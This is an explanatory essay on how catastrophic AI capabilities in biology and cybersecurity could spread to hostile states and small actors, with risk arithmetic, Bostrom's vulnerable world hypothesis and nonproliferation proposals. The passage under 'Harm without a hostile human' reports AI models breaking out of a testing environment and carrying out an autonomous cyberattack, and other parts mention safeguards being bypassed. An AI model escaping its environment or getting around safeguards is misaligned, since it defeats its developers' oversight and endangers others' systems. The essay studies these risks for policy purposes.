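# The spread of catastrophic AI capabilities to hostile actors

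## What it means for a dangerous AI capability to spread

In arms control, proliferation means the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to states and groups that did not have them. Researchers and governments now also use the word for the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. A model with such a capability first runs on one company's computers. Some months later, people in countries with different rules may have a model that can do the same. Most of them will use it for ordinary purposes. The dispute over proliferation is about the few who would use it to cause harm, and how far good conduct by most developers and governments can offset that harm.

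### Catastrophe, capability and uplift

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale. Scholars define the term loosely, but the US Congress gave it a legal definition in December 2022. The definition, in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress defined existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of catastrophic threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war and the intentional or accidental effects of emerging technologies.

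A catastrophic capability is an ability of an AI system that could materially help an actor cause a catastrophe. Most of the debate is about biology and cybersecurity.

Biological weapons are a concern partly because pathogens reproduce. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). Sarin harms only the people it reaches, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a small release of a biological agent could grow into a worldwide calamity because the agent can copy itself. This can happen quickly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

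In cyber, the fear is of attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems. The path to a worldwide catastrophe is less direct here, since an attacker would have to disable many systems at once or keep them down for a long time. AI bears on both conditions, because software agents can work in parallel and without rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures the relevant skill on simulated company networks. One of them requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

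Both kinds of capability are dual-use. A model that finds a software flaw can help the software's owner patch it, and knowledge of how a virus behaves also helps vaccine research. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous part and sell the rest.

A model's test score is a poor guide to the danger it adds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That result measures capability, but the danger depends on uplift, which is how much a model raises an actor's chance of success compared with working without it. Someone with no equipment or laboratory experience may gain little from excellent advice. Researchers try to measure this difference with uplift studies, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*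 (2026) recommends pairing with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. In a typical study, one group works on a task with a model and another works with internet access alone. Because a realistic weapons task could break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention, participants usually attempt a harmless procedure that resembles it, and how well the results apply to weapons work depends on how close the resemblance is.

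Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model adds to the risk from tools already available. Bengio and colleagues note that if each new model looks only slightly riskier than the last, every release can be judged acceptable while the total risk climbs.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program that uses them turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service, such as a chat application or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, although most of their developers keep the training code and data private. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models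 that no outsider can use to models published with all their code and data. The decisive step for proliferation is letting people download the weights, rather than only use the model through a service.

When a model is offered as a service, each request passes through systems that the developer controls. The developer can therefore apply safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. It can also learn from failures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities. A developer can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from public release in the spring of 2026 because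 of its cyber capabilities, and gave access only to selected users.

A closed model is still unsafe, because attackers get past safeguards at a high rate, as Bengio and colleagues report. But its developer can respond by changing a filter for every user at once or by switching the model off.

Publishing a model ends that power. AISI describes the loss as permanent, because users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy still has it. An improved version reaches only those who choose to install it. Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. Some filter dangerous material out of the training data. One estimate in Bengio and colleagues' report is that this resists later tampering ten times better than defences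 added after training. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them for harmful tasks and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the modification methods that exist at the time, and someone may later find a better one and apply it to the published model.

Openness also has benefits. Hospitals and firms can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a minority language or a special task, and rely on it without fear that the supplier will withdraw it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

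### Routes of spread

A capability can reach new actors by any of six routes:

- Open release: the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them.
- Misuse of a hosted service: a hostile user gets help from a closed model despite its safeguards, for as long as the access lasts.
- Theft of weights: an intruder or a disloyal employee copies a closed model and can then run it without the developer's controls.
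- Distillation: another developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so acquires part of its ability without ever holding its weights.
- Leaked methods: knowledge of how to train such a model escapes through departing staff, careless disclosure or espionage.
- Falling cost: as chips and algorithms improve, a result that once took a leading company comes within reach of smaller ones, even if nobody leaks anything.

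The evidence for these routes is uneven. Open release is public, and AISI estimates that cyber capabilities now reach open-weight models four to seven months after they first appear in closed ones, a shorter lag than before. Misuse of hosted services is also well documented, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists illicit distillation among the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's account. Theft is harder to judge because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

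The routes also require different remedies. Better security for a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, and neither security nor account bans can stop computing from getting cheaper.

### The actors

Four types of actor recur in the debate. They differ in their resources, their goals and how much they stand to lose from retaliation.

| Actor | Resources | Intent | Exposure to retaliation |
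|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Laboratories, specialists, intelligence services, large budgets | Advantage over rivals, usually with a wish to survive | High: it has territory, leaders and an economy that others can reach |
| Organised group | Money, premises, division of labour | Anything from ransom to mass killing | Partial: members and assets may be hidden or abroad |
| Small cell | A few people's skills and savings | A shared ideology or grievance | Low until investigators identify its members |
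| Lone individual | One person's skill, time and equipment | The widest range, including a wish to die | Lowest, and sometimes of no concern to the attacker |

The last three are small actors, meaning individuals or groups without the resources of a state. The categories are rough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates novices from highly skilled individuals, who work alone or nearly alone but have postdoctoral expertise. One such person may be more dangerous than a large group of amateurs. We can also infer little about a group's motive from how well organised it is. Aum Shinrikyo had the discipline to mount a coordinated attack, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues it aimed to bring about the end of the world.

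*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing actors more exactly by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. These cover what an actor can do but leave out what the actor wants and fears, on which deterrence depends.

Developers are often vague even about the resources a hostile actor would have. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "terrorists" or "well-resourced", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published nothing on the question, although they are the ones who cannot correct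 a misjudgement after release.

The vagueness matters because the same model helps different actors in different ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes these differences for biology. Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and hands-on experience. An organised group can pool skills and premises to turn information into an operation. States gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, but a modest improvement to a programme with specialists and advanced laboratories could matter more in absolute terms. An insider could belong to any of these categories and use legitimate access to a laboratory to bypass checks that would stop an outsider.

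Differences in skill among cyber attackers may already be fading. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to combine many steps and tools into one operation, rather than in technical skill. In September 2026 the company added that even lone individuals could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to the Associated Press. These are one company's observations of the users it caught, and they are weak evidence about those it missed or about people running open-weight models at home.

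### Harm without a hostile human

An AI system can also do damage that nobody intends. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from what they call rogue AI, in which the problem is controlling the system itself. In an example from July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to OpenAI, the models had broken out of a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*).

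This happened without any criminal or hostile government obtaining anything. Restrictions on who may use a model would not have prevented it, since the source was a leading developer's own test. The argument about the worst actors mainly concerns human misuse, but the two problems can overlap. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, and every product built on a published model inherits its faults.

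### A bomb and a file

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from nuclear policy, but the comparison is only partly accurate. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and require large, expensive plants. States have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but not stopped it, by controlling these materials. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so its owner may not notice, and a thousand copies cost little more than one. Verification, which means checking that a party keeps to a rule or agreement without relying on its word, is therefore much harder for stored weights than for an enrichment plant.

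Few organisations can build a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Using one costs far less. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

A model file is not a weapon in itself, and what else an attacker needs depends on the type of attack. A cyber attacker who has a capable model, a computer and a network connection has much of what an attack requires. A biological attacker must still acquire equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The ease of copying a model therefore matters more for cyber attacks, because some physical obstacles to biological attacks remain and still provide some opportunities for control.

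### Four views on what to do

Nonproliferation policy tries to keep a capability from reaching more actors. Its supporters would guard the weights of the most dangerous models and vet anyone who seeks access. Others expect the capabilities to spread eventually and want to slow them down. This would lengthen the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, and give society more time to prepare. Advocates of open access believe that broad availability helps defenders and checks the power of a few companies and states, and they would put the effort into stronger defences. The most restrictive view is that no barrier or defence will hold for long against such a capability, so the world must either refrain from creating it or police its use everywhere.

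## Why one small actor can outweigh better governance elsewhere

When many people have the means to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them will do so may be high, even if each is very unlikely to. Good conduct by the others does not offset this, because one actor can cause a catastrophe alone.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that N people or organisations hold a catastrophic capability, and that each has the same probability p of causing a global catastrophe with it in a given year. Each gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, we can multiply these probabilities, so the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore

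1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^N is very close to exp(−Np). The risk is then approximately

1 − exp(−Np).

The product Np is the number of catastrophes we would expect in a year. When Np is far below 1, the risk of at least one catastrophe in a year is almost equal to Np, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. At Np = 1 the risk is 63%, and at Np = 3 it is 95%. The formula covers accidents as well as attacks. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) gives an example in which 500 people have a "doomsday button", and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. We would expect five presses in a decade, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

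If some holders are more likely than others to cause a catastrophe, Np becomes the sum of their individual probabilities. One holder with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe adds as much to that sum as 100,000 holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning when they describe the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to create one. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect AI assistants to multiply that number. The chance is proportional only while Np, the expected number of engineered pandemics, is small, and only if the newcomers resemble the people who already have the skills.

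It helps to split p into three factors:

p = a × s × g

Here a is the chance that a holder attempts an attack in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and g is the chance that a successful attack grows into global harm. Restricting access lowers N, deterrence lowers a, safeguards on a model lower s, and a fast vaccine programme would mainly lower g.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A few well-governed developers together have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and better governance cuts that to 0.1%. A million other holders of the capability each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting an attack. One attempt in ten succeeds, and every successful attack becomes global.

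We would expect the million holders to make one attempt a year and cause 0.1 catastrophes, which gives a yearly risk of 9.5%. To find the total risk, we multiply the chances of avoiding a catastrophe from each source and subtract the result from 1. Before governance improves, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that year is 0.99 × 0.905, so the total risk is 10.4%. Afterwards it is 0.999 × 0.905, so the total risk is 9.6%. Better governance removes nine-tenths of the developers' risk but only about 8% of the total. Cutting the number of other holders from 1,000,000 to 900,000 instead would reduce the total slightly more. Over ten years, the total risk is 67% without the improvement in governance and 64% with it.

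Other numbers lead to other conclusions. The table keeps the developers' figures and the one-in-ten success rate, and varies the rest.

| Other holders | Yearly chance that each attempts | Expected attempts per year | Total risk before | Total risk after | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1.01% | 0.11% | 89% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.10% | 0.20% | 82% |
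| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 45% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 8% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 63.6% | 63.2% | 0.5% |

The number of holders and their attempt rate affect the total risk only through their product, the expected number of attempts. At about one attempt per decade worldwide, the other holders add the same 1% risk that the leading developers did at first. Governing the leading developers addresses most of the total risk if attempts are much rarer than that, but makes little difference if attempts are much more common.

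Governance is still worth having in the main example, because it lowers the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.9 points it would achieve if nobody else held the capability. The example treats the number of other holders as fixed. In practice, they may get the capability from a leading developer's model that someone published, stole or distilled. Governance that prevents this also lowers N, so its effect could be far larger than the example suggests.

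### Risk that accumulates over time

Over a long enough period, even a small yearly risk becomes a large one. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used this to estimate how long a civilisation can last once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end it. The estimate was meant to fill in one term of the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy could communicate with others.

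Sotos writes E for the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P for the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which is the earlier formula with y years of exposure. Setting this to one half gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 approximates the natural logarithm of 2. If ten times as many actors gain the ability, the median lifetime falls to a tenth, unless each of them is also ten times less likely to use it.

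Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how far biotechnology could raise it, Sotos counted the names on papers from 2008 to 2015 that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, lists under "genetic techniques". There were more than 1.5 million, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. These people have broadly relevant skills, but Sotos acknowledges that far fewer actually engineer organisms.

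Suppose that new techniques raised the number of holders, E, to 10,000, and that the annual chance of any one of them using the capability, P, were one in ten million. Civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1% within ten years. With a million holders, keeping the ten-year risk down to 1% would require a P below one in a billion, and Sotos doubts that human nature allows a probability that low.

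These lifetimes depend on the values of P, which are guesses. Sotos also assumes that an attack never fails and that E and P stay constant, and the model represents defences only as a reduction in E. A defence against one agent might end that danger within a few years. Sotos replies that new kinds of attack could keep appearing, each needing its own defence, so the world would usually face at least one such danger.

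### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A large N is dangerous only if some technology is both destructive enough and easy enough to use. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether we are likely to invent one, and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

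Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual called "easy nukes", in which physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion using only glass, metal and a battery, without scarce uranium or plutonium. The discoverer would have to keep the method secret, but could persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why. If a government closed its physics departments, the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. Confiscating the materials would be hopeless because they are everywhere. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under harsh surveillance without electricity.

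The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

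He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type 1: mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, as they would if a nuclear first strike became safe for the attacker.
- Type 2b: very many actors have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
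- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and people who mean no harm set it off by accident.

Type 1 concerns small actors, and Bostrom describes a trade-off there between ease and destructiveness. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build a single crude nuclear bomb. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities might well survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. N, a and s could be the same in both cases, with only g differing.

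A Type 1 vulnerability can also arise when each attack does limited damage, if attacks are easy enough. In the "easy nukes" scenario, no individual could destroy civilisation, but Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate. Their motives might include hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also estimates that halving their number would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, whereas halving the number of attackers in the invented example would nearly halve the risk from small actors. The results differ because the formula assumes that one success is enough, while Bostrom treats the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation as uncertain across several orders of magnitude.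 Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it saves civilisation only if the number needed lies within that narrow range. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the chance of that is 5% to 10%. Halving the attackers helps far more where attempts are rare and a single success would be catastrophic.

### Holders who mean well

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make a closely related argument that doesn't depend on malice in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each person independently estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person mistakenly judges it beneficial.

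The probability is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, but p now means the chance that a well-meaning person misjudges a harmful action as good. In the paper's example, errors in estimating the action's value follow a normal distribution, and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person has a 16% chance of misjudging the action, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about one half. A historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits before then but had not.

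The curse differs from Type 1 in its remedy. Well-meaning people can correct for the curse by sharing information, taking a vote or deferring to an institution, as they would under the "principle of conformity" that Bostrom and colleagues propose. None of these measures restrains someone who wants to cause the harm. The principle also has a drawback, because dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved.

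Both arguments apply when a developer decides whether to publish a model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a research team that releases a model with biological capabilities in the hope of saving lives, even though most other teams think the risk is too great. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty developers could each publish a dangerous model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 64%, and publication would raise the number of holders from twenty to perhaps millions, some of them hostile. One developer's good-faith mistake can thus create the large N that the argument about malicious actors depends on.

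### When defenders gain the same capability

So far the success rate s has been fixed, but defenders use AI too, and their gains may cancel the attackers'. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the relative ease of attack and defence changes when both sides invest more.

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's developers and users. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if both find all ten, it is zero. Equal growth on both sides therefore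 helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where a large enough army can hold every part of a front.

They give four conditions that are together sufficient for the pattern:

- Full defensive coverage of any one point defeats an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
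- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it gets through at any point, and fails if it gets through at none.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because large numbers of defensive missiles would get in each other's way. Growth on both sides therefore seems to keep favouring the attacker.

If software follows the pattern, s will rise and then fall as AI gets better at finding flaws, and the danger will be greatest in between. Defenders will eventually gain the advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Their advantage will be larger if both sides use similar tools, because similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

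The model has only one attacker, but proliferation adds more, and against many attackers, patching nearly every flaw may not be enough. Suppose the defender has patched nine of ten flaws, and fifty attackers each find one of the ten at random. The chance that at least one of them finds the unpatched flaw is over 99%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. For these attacks, the second condition is the doubtful one, because defenders would have to detect an outbreak, develop a remedy and deliver it to large populations before the disease spread. They might have to repeat this for each new pathogen.

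### Where the formula can mislead

In practice, holders influence one another, which can raise or lower the risk. When people who would have acted separately decide as a group, the effective number of independent holders, N, falls. Publicity may raise the attempt rate. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack in his scenario, the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would act on it.

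Dependence between successes may matter even more. In the main example, each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, which gives a 63% risk from small actors over ten years. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the available method works for everyone every time and a 90% chance that it never works. The average success rate is the same, but the ten-year risk is only 10%. Uncertainty about a value of P that all holders share therefore makes survival more likely. Sotos's remark that any spread in P around its average makes survival less likely is correct only about differences between holders, where one person bent on destruction can dominate the sum.

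People who want to cause mass death usually lack the ability to do it. Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success rate gives a valid estimate of risk only if those who attempt are as capable as everyone else. For example, if a tenth of holders would always succeed and the rest would always fail, the average success rate is one in ten. But if only those who would fail make attempts, the risk is zero.

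In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable temperament and a promising career to lose. There have been exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei worries that AI will break the correlation by giving a disturbed and unskilled person the competence of a trained virologist. In the formula, this raises s for the people whose a is highest. The number of users is then a poor measure of the danger, since giving a model to another 100,000 contented biologists may add less risk than giving effective help to one determined amateur.

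Amodei considers the best counterargument to be that such people may not use the capability even if they have it. A biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker and is hard to aim at a chosen enemy. These obstacles keep the chance that any one person attacks low. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

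Most attacks can also do only limited harm, so g is close to zero for any single one. A catastrophe then requires many successes close together, and the formula for "at least one" no longer applies. If it takes ten successful, independent attacks in a year, the risk is about 3% when we expect five successes, 54% when we expect ten and over 99% when we expect twenty. At the 0.1 expected successes of the main example, it is practically zero. The risk therefore stays low until attacks become common, then rises sharply. The limit on harm is probably lower for cyberattacks, which Amodei thinks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people on the same scale. Harm is least limited for contagious pathogens, because they spread on their own.

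Estimates of survival time depend heavily on what counts as the end. Sotos describes an earlier model by Joshua Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before its numbers fell below 4,000. But at those rates there would be about a thousand releases in the first year, so civilisation would collapse almost at once. If the first attack counts as the end, as it does in Sotos's model, the median lifetime would be about six hours.

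The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the ceiling is rising. In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also warns that reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. The lack of a documented trend is a good reason to start from a low estimate of g and to ask for specific evidence before raising it, although past data could not reveal a capability that nobody has had yet.

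Finally, states and developers may be the larger danger even though there are few of them. Bostrom's Type 2a covers this case, with the Cold War as his example. He cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than a 50% chance of avoiding nuclear war, although scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think war was always very unlikely. Spread evenly over 45 years, a 50% chance of war is about 1.5% a year, with only two holders. AI developers could add accidents and loss of control to the risks from states. If states and developers in the invented example carried a 20% yearly risk and governance cut it to 2%, the total would fall from 27.6% to 11.3%, even with the million other holders unchanged.

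## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept that states may be more dangerous than small actors, because they treat the two differently. A government has territory and an economy to lose, so its rivals can influence its choices. Terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to limit their capabilities.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

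*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, sets out in detail separate approaches to superpowers and other actors. Between superpowers, they expect a standoff called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each side threatens to sabotage any AI project that endangers it. To keep weapons-grade capabilities from everyone else, they would protect chips, model weights and safeguards.

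Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the buyer said they were. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are physical goods that few organisations can make, and they largely determine how capable the resulting model is. The three cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing behind a model and its benchmark performance. But we cannot infer from this correlation how much computing a particular dangerous capability requires. That amount falls as algorithms improve, so a limit that prevents a group from developing the capability this year may not do so in three years.

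Proponents of keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach want model weights secured well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who might leak a model on principle. They do not aim to stop the best intelligence services, because that could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff. At least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. Proponents also consider theft by a rival superpower less dangerous than publication, because publication would give the model to terrorists as well.

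Developers that offer models as a service would add identity checks to their other safeguards, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous new user could not. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year. They would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause mass harm.

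The strategy is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states. It does not exclude China or Russia, and it depends on their help. It would therefore leave several actors with these capabilities, some of them hostile to one another.

The comparison with pathogens comes from a rule for dual-use technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and the harm could become catastrophic. They regard cases where the harm stays local as debatable. They would restrict AI help with biological weapons because a cure takes longer to develop than an outbreak takes to spread, and AI help with attacks on infrastructure because utilities may run unpatched software for years. They make an exception for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser.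 Someone who disagrees about whether attackers or defenders benefit more can accept the rule and still reject the restrictions.

### Why imperfect barriers might be enough

Nobody can monitor millions of users, but a regulator may be able to monitor the developers whose models those users would need. Frontier models require chips that few companies produce, and most of those chips sit in large data centres. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) counts at least seven developers in China alone whose models raise security concerns, but the total number of developers is still thousands of times smaller than the number of people who could download a published model.

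When a government is unsure whether a model is dangerous, it makes sense to wait for better tests before allowing its public release. If it holds back a model that turns out to be harmless, it loses some months of benefit and can reverse the decision, but if it allows the release of a dangerous one, the error lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. Some uncertainty always remains, however, so without a rule for when to stop waiting, this reasoning would justify withholding every model for ever.

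Supporters also argue that an imperfect barrier is much better than none. In the previous section's invented example, the million small actors create a 63% risk over ten years. If the capability reaches them two years late, the risk over the same decade is 55%. If a barrier instead keeps out 90% of them for the whole decade, the risk falls to about 10%.

The last figure is correct only if the people who get through are typical, which is unlikely, because those who most want to attack will try hardest to get through. If the remaining tenth account for half of all attempts, the ten-year risk is 39%. That is still a large reduction, but far smaller than one would expect from the number of users excluded.

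Barriers to dangerous capabilities work best against people with little skill. A state programme can steal a model or do without one, but an amateur may not be able to get past an identity check or remove a safeguard. Amateurs are also the people Amodei worries about most. However, the barrier fails if one skilled person removes the safeguards from a published model and shares the result, so the case for restricting open release is stronger than the case for any particular filter.

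### Who wants limits, and where they would draw them

The most specific proposal for open-weight models comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who suggest an international agreement to prohibit publication of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the ability of an expert virologist. Such thresholds are hard to set. OpenAI's o3 has already outscored most experts at virology troubleshooting, and if open-weight models trail by a year or less, some have probably done the same by now. A threshold based on uplift would be closer to the danger, but uplift studies are slower and harder to run than tests.

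Concern about open release extends beyond American strategists. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, Lopez Conte (2026) of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source models among malicious non-state actors.

Most American proposals cover dangerous models in general. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A release can be reversed only if the model is closed. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The same month, Stan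 reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval before any advanced model is released. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, would require independent testing even before a developer uses such a system, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

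The threshold for intervention is also in dispute. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. That is far below a global catastrophe, so such a law could cover many cases where the argument about irreversible worldwide harm does not apply. Those cases would need a separate justification.

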